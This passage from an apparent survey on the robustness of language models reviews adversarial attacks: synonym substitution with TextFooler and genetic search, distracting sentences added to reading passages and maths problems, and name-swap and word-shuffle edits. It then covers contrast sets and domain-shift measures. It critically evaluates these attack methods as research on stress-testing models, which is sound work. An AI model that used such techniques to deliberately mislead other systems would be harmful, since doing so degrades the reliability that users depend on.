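| MNLI | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

TextFooler typically needed 166 queries on MR, where sentences average 20 words. An exhaustive search could need quadrillions. Much of TextFooler's success comes from the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3% on MR and 59.2% on SNLI. BERT's predictions seem to depend heavily on a few words, and a synonym for one of those can have different associations. "Horrific", for example, may appear in favourable reviews of horror films.

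The edits are also partly specific to the model under attack. Two other networks still correctly classified about 85% of the IMDb reviews that had fooled BERT, but only 55% to 58% of the SNLI examples.

### Do the edits keep the meaning?

All these figures assume that the edit does not change the correct label. Jin and colleagues checked this with two judges per task, who gave the original and edited texts the same label in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI. Alzantot and colleagues had 20 volunteers label 100 edited reviews, and 92.3% of the responses matched the original sentiment. By these measures, most edits keep the correct label, but some change it. In an example from Jin and colleagues, "kid" is replaced with "girl". If the first sentence only mentions a kid running, it does not follow that a girl is running, so a model that changes its answer to neutral is right.

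Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) were much more critical in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They asked people to rate their agreement that the edits preserved the meaning, on a scale where 4 meant "agree" and 5 "strongly agree". TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. In one review, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changed from positive to negative, which is a reasonable reading of the new text. A grammar checker found more errors after the edit in 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's.

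The earlier studies also asked about similarity and got better results. Morris and colleagues suggest that people may call two sentences similar just because few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. But their standard is stricter than a sentiment test needs, because an edit can alter the meaning somewhat, or break the grammar, and leave the review just as negative. A low rating for meaning therefore doesn't prove that the model was right to change its answer.

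Morris and colleagues tested how much TextFooler's success depended on poor substitutes by keeping its search but tightening its filters. They required closer synonyms and greater similarity between the original and edited sentences, using human ratings to help set the thresholds. They also rejected any edit that introduced a grammatical error. The table shows how often each version of the attack succeeded against BERT.

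| Dataset | Success, original filters | Success, strict filters | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

Requiring closer synonyms reduced the attack's success rate the most. Without this requirement, the rate went back up to between 53% and 87%, whereas dropping the grammar check added less than two percentage points. Most of the successful attacks on BERT had therefore relied on words only loosely related to the originals, rather than on bad grammar.

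Between one text in twenty and one in seven still had an edit that passed the strict filters and made BERT give a wrong answer. For example, the label for a review that advised readers to "skip the film" and buy the soundtrack changed to positive when "film" was changed to "films". These rates probably understate the weakness, since strict filters also reject some good synonyms and the attack replaces only single words. A failed search also does not prove that no harmful substitution exists, although some methods covered in a later section can prove this for a stated set of substitutes.

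Differences in filters also distort comparisons between attacks. Jin and colleagues reported higher success rates for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for their genetic attack, which suggested that TextFooler had the better search. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches on MR with TextFooler's filters, the genetic search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's 91.1%, though the genetic search needed about 40 times as many queries. TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from looser filters. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) presents a newer genetic attack, GAversary, and reports that it lowers accuracy more than competing attacks. Such a comparison is informative only if all the attacks have to meet the same standard for an acceptable edit.

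### Filtering the attacks by hand

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used human checks on a larger scale to build AdvGLUE, the benchmark described in *Adversarial GLUE*. They ran 14 kinds of attack on five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. They kept automatically generated examples only if three different models got them wrong, and discarded word-level edits that changed more than 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each remaining example, and it was kept only if at least four chose the original label.

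On SST-2, the short film reviews, the automatic attacks succeeded 63% of the time on average before filtering and 6% afterwards. The paper's summary overstates the share of examples that changed the meaning or misled human readers, putting it at around 90%. The automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples, mostly for not fooling all three models or for changing too many words, neither of which makes the label wrong. Of the examples that people did see, about 30% to 40% failed because the labellers disagreed and another 20% to 30% because the label had changed. So roughly half or more of these were unusable, which is still a serious problem. Typos held up better than synonyms, and the labellers generally agreed most about misspelled examples.

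On the finished benchmark, the large version of BERT scored 33.7%, compared with 85.8% on the ordinary tests. DeBERTa, a newer model, fell from 92.7% to 60.9%. The benchmark is more useful for comparing models on the same carefully checked examples than for estimating how often a typical edit causes an error. Wang, Xu and colleagues selected many of the examples because they had fooled BERT-family models, and the benchmark also includes difficult questions that people wrote to trick models.

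The validity problem persists in tests of current models, as the Maslow question in Kostić and colleagues' synonym version of MMLU illustrates.

### Paraphrase rules

Paraphrasing a whole sentence could avoid clumsy substitutes. According to Jin and colleagues, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) generated paraphrases automatically by translating sentences into another language and back, a method called back-translation. From these paraphrases they extracted general rewording rules that fool a model but preserve meaning. One such rule might change "what is" to "what's" wherever it occurs. People judged the resulting adversarial examples to be better than those written by humans. A rule is also more useful to a developer than a one-off substitution, because a rule that causes errors reveals a pattern to fix.

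AdvGLUE suggests a trade-off between keeping a sentence's meaning and fooling the model. One of its methods restructures sentences with a neural paraphraser. On SST-2, it fooled the models 65% of the time, but only 7% after filtering. Another method applies fixed templates designed to keep the meaning. Even before filtering, it succeeded less than 1% of the time on SST-2 and at most 6.6% on any of the five tasks. These low rates don't prove that the models handle paraphrases well, because they may partly reflect how few sentences fit the templates.

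### A distracting sentence

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) reasoned that most edits to a sentence change its meaning, so they left the SQuAD passages intact and added a sentence at the end. In one passage, John Elway wins Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. A system correctly answered Elway when asked which quarterback was 38 in that game. After Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the system answered Jeff Dean.

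They built such sentences from the questions in four steps. Take the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

First, the program changes key words in the question to antonyms or to similar names and numbers, so that "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". This keeps the added sentence from answering the original question. Second, it chooses a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as "Central Park". Third, it turns the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Finally, five crowd workers each correct the English, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the true answer. The attack tries every approved version and uses the one that produces the worst answer from the model.

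Jia and Liang tested 16 published systems using the F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. Adding the most damaging approved sentence lowered the average score from 75.4 to 36.4. Adding an approved sentence at random still lowered it to 46.6, so about three-quarters of the loss occurred without any search for the most damaging sentence. Human accuracy fell by only 3.4 points in the random version, from 92.6 to 89.2.

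To check that the added sentences didn't answer the questions, Jia and Liang read 100 of the cases in which one system had failed. They found only one where the added sentence could be taken as an answer. Among the four systems they studied in detail, 96.6% of the wrong answers came from the added sentence.

Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability. A model that changes its verdict because of a synonym reacts too strongly to a harmless difference, whereas these systems reacted too weakly to an important one. They treated a sentence about Champ Bowl XXXIV as if it were about Super Bowl XXXIII, apparently because so many of the words matched. Systems were more likely to withstand the attack when the question shared an exact phrase with the original passage. (The next section covers tests that deliberately change the correct answer.)

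Training on such examples did not solve the problem. One system's F1 score on the attacked passages rose from 34.8 to 70.4 after retraining with automatically generated distractors. But when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the beginning of the passage and used different fake answers, the retrained system scored 39.2, against 34.3 for the original. The retrained system had mostly learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

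### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Irrelevant additions can cause errors even in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) tested such additions in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*. To save money, they searched for additions that caused errors in DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model, and then tried them on DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. GPT-4o proposed text to put before or after a problem, V3 answered, and another model checked the answer, for up to 20 rounds. For 574 of 1,618 problems, they found an addition that led V3 to a wrong answer, and 114 of these additions also led R1 to a wrong answer.

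Rajeev and colleagues then checked the successful attacks by hand. Only 60% of the altered problems kept their original meaning, and R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of those. That leaves roughly 55 genuine errors out of 114, some of which R1 might have made anyway.

One of their examples shows how hard it is to add truly irrelevant text. Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and takes ten months to pay back the cost, so her monthly revenue must be $4,000. When the line "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments" was added, the model's answer changed to $4,625. That answer is correct if Kim saves a fifth of her monthly profit, because her profit would be $3,125, leaving $2,500 a month after savings to pay back the cost. The model seems to have treated the advice as part of the problem, and a student might well do the same. A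 similar ambiguity can arise in the template-based mathematics benchmarks covered in a later section.

Rajeev and colleagues took three sentences from the successful attacks, choosing ones that can follow any problem, and added them to 225 new problems. The table shows how many times higher the error rate was with the added sentences than on the unaltered problems. The second model is smaller and was trained on R1's outputs.

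| Added sentence | R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to save 20% of earnings | 1.7× | 1.94× |
| "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives" | 1.0× | 1.24× |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0× | 1.24× |
| An error with any of the three | 3.0× | 2.83× |

The cat sentence had no effect on R1, despite the paper's title and the claim in its summary that the sentence more than doubles the chance of an error. The other two added sentences are not really irrelevant, since one can be mistaken for a condition of the problem and the other is a hint. In one geometry problem, R1 found no solution that fitted the conditions and answered 175 because the question had suggested that number.

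The tripling of R1's error rate, from 1.5% to 4.5%, probably also overstates the sentences' effect. The higher figure counts a problem as wrong if any of the three sentences led to an error, which gives R1 three chances to fail instead of one. Three independent attempts with a 1.5% error rate would produce at least one error on 4.4% of problems even if the sentences had no effect. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives 8.2%, and the observed rate was 8.0%. Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, so the sentences may have some real effect, though probably one much smaller than a tripling.

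The additions also made answers longer. R1's response more than doubled in length in 16% of cases, and OpenAI's o1's did in 10%. Some of these increases would have occurred without any addition, since a reasoning model's responses vary in length from one attempt to the next.

Distractors that resemble the problem do far more harm than an unrelated fact about cats. *DAGGER* (2026) added irrelevant information to mathematics problems in Bangla. On one set of problems, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5, a small model with 3 billion parameters, fell from 53.7% to 13.0%. Reasoning models did better but still lost 14 to 20 percentage points, and they used about five times as many tokens per problem as standard models. The most damaging additions gave quantities for a person or thing related to the problem's subject, much as Jia and Liang's sentences described a similar quarterback in a similar game. These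 results come from small models in a language with relatively little training text, so the largest models of 2026 could have much smaller losses.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) examined attention in a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, when simple arithmetic problems contained irrelevant figures, such as the probable weights of a cat and a dog. The model paid much more attention to the irrelevant text when it got the answer wrong. That attention may cause the error, but a model that had already started using the wrong figures would also attend to them more.

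## What if an edit should change the answer and the model does not notice?

A classifier that labels every review positive is perfectly stable but useless, so a robust system must also change its answer when an edit changes the correct answer.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, treat the two kinds of failure side by side. Write O(x) for the correct label of x, and x′ for an edited version of an input that the model f labels correctly. The model should then meet two requirements:

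$$\text{if } O(x') = O(x), \text{ then } f(x') = f(x)$$

$$\text{if } O(x') \neq O(x), \text{ then } f(x') = O(x')$$

Chen and colleagues call an edited input fickle if the model changes its answer even though the correct answer stays the same, and obstinate if the model keeps its answer even though the correct answer changes. The typo and synonym attacks in the last two sections could find only fickle inputs, because they relied on the correct answer staying the same.

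### One review in three versions

A contrast set tests whether a model changes its answer when it should. It consists of a test example and a few versions of it with small edits that change the correct answer. The table shows a made-up set and the answers of two bad classifiers. One labels a text "negative" whenever it contains "fails", and the other labels every text "positive".

| Version | Correct label | "Fails" classifier | "Positive" classifier |
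|---|---|---|---|
| The premise is good, but the film fails to move us. | Negative | Negative | Positive |
| The premise is good, and the film manages to move us. | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| The premise is good, and the film never fails to move us. | Positive | Negative | Positive |

Both classifiers get two of the three right, for an accuracy of 67%. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed a stricter score, contrast consistency, which counts a set only if the model gets every member right. Both classifiers score zero. (In the first section, "consistency" meant giving the same answer to every version, which here would be a mistake.)

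Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets. Researchers who knew each dataset well wrote the edits by hand, usually in one to three minutes each, and did not select the ones that fooled a model. The table shows six of the datasets, each with a model that was at or near the best of its time.

| Dataset and task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM (is an argument for or against a claim?) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
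| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic on a passage) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2 (is a sentence true of two pictures?) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| UD English (sentence structure) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Across all ten, consistency was between 11.5 and 47.4 points below the ordinary score. Some of that gap exists because getting every answer in a set right is harder than getting one right. NLVR2 has about two edits per set, so a model with these accuracies and unrelated errors would get all three answers right about 28% of the time, close to the actual 30.1%.

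In the test of sentence structure, the parser had to decide, for example, whether "with" belongs to "talks" ("They demanded talks with local US commanders") or to "demanded" ("They demanded talks with great urgency"). It got both versions right 17.3% of the time, compared with the roughly 30% expected if its errors on the two were unrelated. Gardner and colleagues concluded that the parser mostly ignored what came after "with". When it was right about one version, it was therefore usually wrong about the other.

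The film reviews show a milder form of the same failure. Each IMDb set pairs a review with one edited version, and the edit reverses the correct label. Since there are only two labels, a model that gets exactly one version right must have given both the same label. If BERT's 93.8% accuracy also holds for the original versions of the edited reviews, its scores imply that it gave both versions the same label in roughly 22% of pairs, which accounts for nearly all its failures.

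The edits were not much harder for people. On four datasets where the researchers tested one another, human scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points. The largest drop was on Quoref, a reading test on which the model's score fell by 15.1 points.

Kaushik and colleagues had already run a similar test with crowd workers, who rewrote film reviews to reverse the verdict while changing as little as possible. One worker changed a "worst" scene to a "wildest" one and raised the rating from three stars to eight. The accuracy of a simple word-counting classifier fell from 80.0% on the original reviews to 51.0% on the rewritten ones, which is no better than guessing. BERT, trained on the same 1,700 reviews, dropped only from 87.4% to 82.2%.

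BERT did much worse on natural language inference. After training on about 500,000 SNLI pairs, it scored 90.4% on ordinary pairs, 74.3% when workers had edited the second sentence and 54.3% when they had edited the first. A model that bases its answer mainly on the second sentence will often miss a change to the first, and a later section explains why SNLI encourages this. The edited pairs may also be harder or more debatable. In one, a man stands on a riverbank "with only a camera", which supposedly contradicts "He is fishing". (The rewritten texts also serve as training data, as a later section describes.)

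### Questions with the wrong name

In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) searched for edits to a question that should change a model's answer but don't. They trained BERT on SQuAD2.0, a version of SQuAD in which the passage doesn't answer some questions, so the model could reply that there was no answer. In one passage, the Spanish rename Fort Caroline "San Mateo". BERT gave that name with 98% probability when the question was about Fort Caroline. When the researchers replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer" in the question, BERT gave the same answer with 99% probability.

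Their program swaps names in the question for others, usually of the same type, such as one country for another. If ŷ is the model's original answer, an edit succeeds only when

$$P(\hat{y} \mid x') > P(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

so the model must become more confident in its old answer, not merely keep it. With one swap and 32 randomly chosen names to try, the program succeeded on 34% of the questions that BERT had tried to answer. With up to six swaps and 256 names to try at each step, it succeeded on 54.7%. When Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 of the successful edits, 84 were well-formed questions that needed a different answer or had none. Swapping ordinary words instead of names succeeded on up to 95% of questions, but only 51 of 100 of those edits were valid.

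This is a worst-case result, like the search for the most damaging typo. For about half the questions, at least one wrong name can be swapped in without changing BERT's answer. BERT does not ignore names in general, since it rarely gives the old answer to a random question from elsewhere. RoBERTa, a later model of the same design, failed on 34.5% of questions. *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (2020) reports that 12 other reading-comprehension set-ups also did poorly when the meaning changed.

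Welbl and colleagues then added questions with randomly swapped names to the training data, labelled as unanswerable. This lowered BERT's failure rate from 54.7% to 18.9% and left its overall F1 score unchanged at 76.5. However, the model became more likely to classify questions as unanswerable. Its F1 score fell from 77.1 to 72.2 on answerable questions, while its accuracy on unanswerable ones rose from 76.0% to 80.7%. The extra training also raised F1 from 66.0 to 70.3 on Jia and Liang's passages with a distracting sentence. This makes sense because both tests require a model to check the names in the question against the passage.

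### Shuffled words

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) made a more drastic edit by shuffling the words of one sentence in each example. The examples were split evenly between two labels, and BERT and two related models had classified them correctly before the shuffle. On five of six GLUE tasks, the models still gave the same answer for between 76% and 89% of the examples.

Keeping the old answer isn't always a mistake, since a scrambled version of "the film's performances are thrilling" still looks like praise. Deciding whether two Quora questions are duplicates is a better test, because a scrambled question no longer makes sense as a question. Half the pairs were not duplicates originally, so a model that rejected every scrambled duplicate would keep about 50% of its predictions. The models kept 83%, so they still accepted at least 66% of the scrambled duplicates.

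A person might also guess what a scrambled question was meant to ask, so Pham and colleagues tried swapping only two nouns, as in "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" The models kept 87% of their predictions on the Quora task, so they still labeled at least 74% of the altered duplicates as duplicates.

The sixth task was to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and there the models rejected nearly all the shuffled sentences. They could evidently use word order when the labels depended on it, but the other five tasks rarely required it.

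### Does training for stability make this worse?

Many defences against synonym attacks train a model to give the edited text the same label as the original. The model may then learn to ignore small edits in general, including ones that should change the label. Chen and colleagues explain that these methods treat texts close to the original as equivalent, but changing "employers" to "employee" may keep a sentence closer to the original than a harmless synonym does. In that case, a model trained to give the same label to all texts within the synonym's distance of the original will also give that label to the text whose meaning has changed.

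To test this, they trained BERT and RoBERTa on the inference dataset MNLI in several ways. A2T trains on synonym edits that an attack has found, while SAFER replaces random words with synonyms throughout training. They then attacked each model by swapping in synonyms, which should not change its answer, or a single antonym, which usually should. The table shows how often each attack succeeded, so lower is better in both columns.

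| Model and training | Synonym attack | Antonym attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT, A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| BERT, SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT, balanced | 26.7% | 35.5% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa, balanced | 27.3% | 38.7% |

SAFER made the models much more stable but raised antonym errors by about 6 points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa. A2T gave a smaller gain in stability and barely affected antonym errors. So training for stability can make a model more likely to miss edits that should change its answer, but it doesn't always. All the antonym figures are probably too high, because some antonyms leave the correct label unchanged, but this matters less when comparing training methods.

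The balanced method is Chen and colleagues' own. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\alpha\, d(x, x_{\text{syn}}) + \beta \max(0,\; m - d(x, x_{\text{ant}}))$$

Here d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts, and α and β set the weight of each part. The first part pulls the synonym version towards the original, and the second pushes the antonym version away until it is at least m apart. Antonym errors fell by 22 points for BERT and 17 for RoBERTa, but synonym attacks succeeded more than twice as often as after SAFER. The training used the same kind of antonym swap as the test, so the method might not help with other changes of meaning, such as a different number.

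### Old puzzles with new answers

Large language models make a similar error with famous puzzles. In one, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third opens or closes every third one depending on its current state, and so on. After all 100 people have passed, ten lockers are open. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) stopped the puzzle after the second person, so the answer is obviously 50. Google's Gemini still answered 10.

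When 97 puzzles were simplified in this way, all ten models tested did worse on the easy versions. GPT-4o fell from 75% to 20%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 94% to 63%, and OpenAI's o3 from 88% to 74%. These figures exaggerate how often such errors occur, because the puzzle writers were instructed to keep revising until large models got the new version wrong.

Malek and colleagues attribute the errors to memory of the original puzzles. When they gave 64 of the easy puzzles a new setting and wording, all nine models they tested improved. But they had kept a reworded puzzle only if a strong model solved it, which made improvement more likely, and o3's five-point gain amounts to about three puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers are better evidence. Human readers found steps or assumptions from the original puzzle in 34 of its 97 answers, and in 20 of those 34 the model had essentially repeated the old solution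 and got the new puzzle wrong.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *The Riddle Riddle* and do not describe selecting difficult items in this way. They removed the trick from 30 riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is his horse. In the new version he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation. The table compares four of the nine models with 100 people, each of whom answered six questions.

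| | Original riddles | Trick removed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |

In about 91% of their errors on the altered versions, the models looked for a trick that was no longer there. Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. But memory doesn't make the error inevitable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recited 43% of the riddles almost exactly, yet their scores on the altered versions differed by more than 50 points.

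The altered riddles are slightly unfair because many still end with "How is this possible?", which suggests a trick. People got a fifth of them wrong. Extended reasoning might also have helped the models, which answered without it. In Malek and colleagues' study, the reasoning models solved 60% to 74% of the simplified puzzles, while the others solved 18% to 49%. A later section covers errors on familiar-looking questions, including those in Humanity's First Exam, a 2026 benchmark.

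## How much accuracy is lost on another dataset for the same task?

The tests so far edited existing texts. In the other kind of test, a researcher trains a model on one dataset, the source, and scores it on a separate dataset for the same task, the target, with no further training. Most early experiments used reading comprehension because many teams had built datasets in the same format as SQuAD.

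In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD and tested it on four other datasets. In TriviaQA, quiz enthusiasts wrote the questions and researchers found passages for them afterwards. In QuAC, a student questions a teacher about a Wikipedia article. QA-SRL questions are about who did what in a single sentence, and QA-ZRE questions are about facts such as where a person studied. The second column of F1 scores is for a BERT model trained on examples from all five datasets and two NLI datasets.

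| Test dataset | Trained on SQuAD only | Trained on all the datasets |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 86.5 | 85.4 |
| QA-SRL | 77.5 | 85.0 |
| QuAC | 56.2 | 60.0 |
| QA-ZRE | 55.3 | 88.2 |
| TriviaQA | 35.6 | 72.5 |

Yogatama and colleagues concluded from the first column that the model had learned a dataset rather than a task, but the second column only partly supports this. The SQuAD model scored 30 points lower on QuAC than on SQuAD, and training on QuAC's own examples recovered only about four of those points, so QuAC is mostly just harder for BERT. On TriviaQA, the same kind of training doubled the score. The gain was 37 points, well above the margin of error of roughly five points for a test with only 300 questions.

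### Two ways to measure the loss

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, turn this comparison into a definition. Write A(S→T) for the score of a model that trained on S and was then tested on T. There are two possible reference points for the loss:

$$\text{source drop} = A(S\to S) - A(S\to T)$$

$$\text{target drop} = A(T\to T) - A(S\to T)$$

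Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{source drop} = \text{target drop} + [\,A(S\to S) - A(T\to T)\,]$$

The term in brackets compares two models, each trained and tested on its own dataset, so it does not measure transfer. It is positive when the target dataset is harder. Most papers report only the source drop, which combines this difference in difficulty with the loss from transfer.

Talmor and Berant (2019) found that the two measures can be far apart. In *MultiQA*, they trained BERT on 75,000 examples from each of several datasets and tested every model on the others. NewsQA has questions about CNN articles. SearchQA has questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, with Google snippets as passages, and the version of TriviaQA used here also has Google snippets. The scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the correct one.

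| Source → target | Source model on source | Target model on target | Source model on target | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD → NewsQA | 78.0 | 46.0 | 31.8 | 46.2 | 14.2 |
| NewsQA → SQuAD | 46.0 | 78.0 | 60.4 | −14.4 | 17.6 |
| TriviaQA → SearchQA | 60.7 | 52.2 | 39.2 | 21.5 | 13.0 |
| SearchQA → TriviaQA | 52.2 | 60.7 | 53.2 | −1.0 | 7.5 |
| SQuAD → SearchQA | 78.0 | 52.2 | 8.4 | 69.6 | 43.8 |
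| SearchQA → SQuAD | 52.2 | 78.0 | 23.3 | 28.9 | 54.7 |

The source drop shows a severe loss when moving from SQuAD to NewsQA and a gain when moving the other way, but the target drop is about equally large in both directions. A developer who trained on NewsQA and saw the score rise on SQuAD would have no reason to suspect a problem, although training on SQuAD would have given 18 points more.

For each target dataset, Talmor and Berant also compared the model trained on it with the best model trained on another dataset. The transferred model scored 31.5% lower on average, in relative terms. This estimate is favourable to transfer because they chose the best source after seeing the results. Models transferred best between similar datasets, such as the two sets of quiz questions. On ComplexQuestions, a model trained on TriviaQA beat the model trained on the target, by 35.4% to 30.8%, because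 ComplexQuestions has only 1,300 training examples.

Calderon and colleagues measured both drops for more than 14,000 combinations of model, source and target. Among fine-tuned models, differences in difficulty (the bracket above) accounted for 83% of the variation in the source drop for NLI and 75% for question answering. But each of these tasks used a single dataset, with genres of MNLI or topics within SQuAD as the sources and targets. The largest DeBERTa model lost an average of only 1.5 points between genres and 0.4 between topics. It lost 21.8 points on a task that combined several datasets, which involves finding each thing a reviewer mentions and deciding whether the opinion of it is favourable. Some of that loss must come from vocabulary, since people praise different features of laptops and restaurants. Still, changing the topic within a dataset seems a much milder test than changing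 the dataset.

Training on several sources does not remove the gap. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in which ten teams trained systems on six question-answering datasets and the organisers tested them on twelve others. The best system averaged 84.1 F1 on the six and 72.5 on the twelve. But differences in difficulty make this comparison hard to interpret too. The teams could check their systems on examples from half of the twelve datasets, while the organisers kept the other half secret. The best system still did better on the secret half, averaging 76.1 against 68.9.

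### The same questions about different texts

These datasets differ in much more than their passages. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) changed only the passages. They repeated the procedure used to create SQuAD, giving crowd workers the same instructions and the same pay, adjusted for inflation, and built four new test sets of roughly 8,000 to 10,000 questions each. The passages came from Wikipedia articles not used in SQuAD, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products.

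They ran more than 100 systems that other researchers had submitted to SQuAD's public ranking. For a human comparison, the graduate students and postdocs among the authors practised on 500 SQuAD questions, then answered about 1,000 from each test set. The table shows how many F1 points each lost relative to SQuAD.

| | New Wikipedia | *New York Times* | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average system | 1.5 | 3.8 | 14.0 | 17.4 |
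| BERT (large version) | 1.9 | 2.1 | 11.5 | 11.9 |
| People | 2.7 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

Scores barely changed on the new Wikipedia set, which served as the control, so the repeated procedure was close to the original. The results also show that years of competition had not tuned the systems to SQuAD's particular test questions. Such tuning would at some point have stopped gains on SQuAD from carrying over to new questions, but each extra point on SQuAD went with about 0.9 points on the new set, even among the best systems. The top system lost 2.7 points, more than the average, but people lost just as much.

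People's accuracy fell about as much on new Wikipedia passages as on Reddit and Amazon text, which suggests that the change of text had almost no effect on them, but it lowered the systems' accuracy a great deal. Miller and colleagues checked whether the new questions were harder in some measurable way. About a fifth of the Reddit and Amazon questions needed general knowledge to connect the wording of the question to the passage, compared with 8% in SQuAD. They adjusted separately for this, for the type of answer, and for differences in grammar between question and passage, but each adjustment explained little of the systems' drop in accuracy.

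The human scores are the best evidence that the loss is a failure of the models, because they show that the answers are in the text and that a careful reader can find them. But Miller and colleagues collected only test questions, so nobody could train a 2020 system on Amazon reviews, measure its accuracy, and work out the target drop.

The measured loss can depend heavily on the scoring method. XLNet, then the top system on SQuAD, lost nearly 10 F1 points on the *New York Times* passages but 40 points on exact matches. Most of the affected answers must have overlapped with the correct ones without matching them word for word. Close variants of XLNet did not show this gap, and cleaning up the punctuation did not fix it.

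### The accuracy line

Miller and colleagues plotted each system's SQuAD score against its score on a new test set, and the points fell close to a straight line. On the Amazon test set, SQuAD scores accounted for 89% of the variation in scores, and each extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.36 extra points. Systems that did better on SQuAD therefore lost less. BiDAF, an older system, fell 21 points, from 77.2 to 56.2, while the large version of BERT fell about 12, from 92.7 to 80.8.

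A straight line cannot hold all the way up, because no score can pass 100. The fit improves after a transformation that stretches the scale near its ends:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{score on target}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{score on source})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The constants α and β depend on the pair of datasets. With this change, the line accounted for 94% of the variation on Amazon.

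The line gives a way to ask whether a training method makes a model more robust or only better in general. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, fitted it to fully fine-tuned models, using SQuAD as the source and the average over 15 other datasets as the target. If L is the fitted line, a model's effective robustness is

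$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{score on targets} - L(\text{score on source})$$

Suppose fine-tuned models that score 80 on SQuAD typically score 60 on another dataset. A new model that scores 80 on SQuAD and 66 on the other dataset has an effective robustness of 6 points. A model that scores 90 and 70 would have none if the trend among fine-tuned models predicts 70 for a SQuAD score of 90.

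Across more than 350 models, few design or training choices moved a fine-tuned model off the line. Architecture made no difference, and size made very little. Training only a small fraction of a model's parameters did not help, and neither did two methods designed to improve robustness. The clear exceptions were models with little or no training on SQuAD. Those that answered from an instruction alone, or from a prompt with a few worked examples, lay well above the line. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-type models on more SQuAD examples, from 16 up to 1,024, the models' effective robustness fell.

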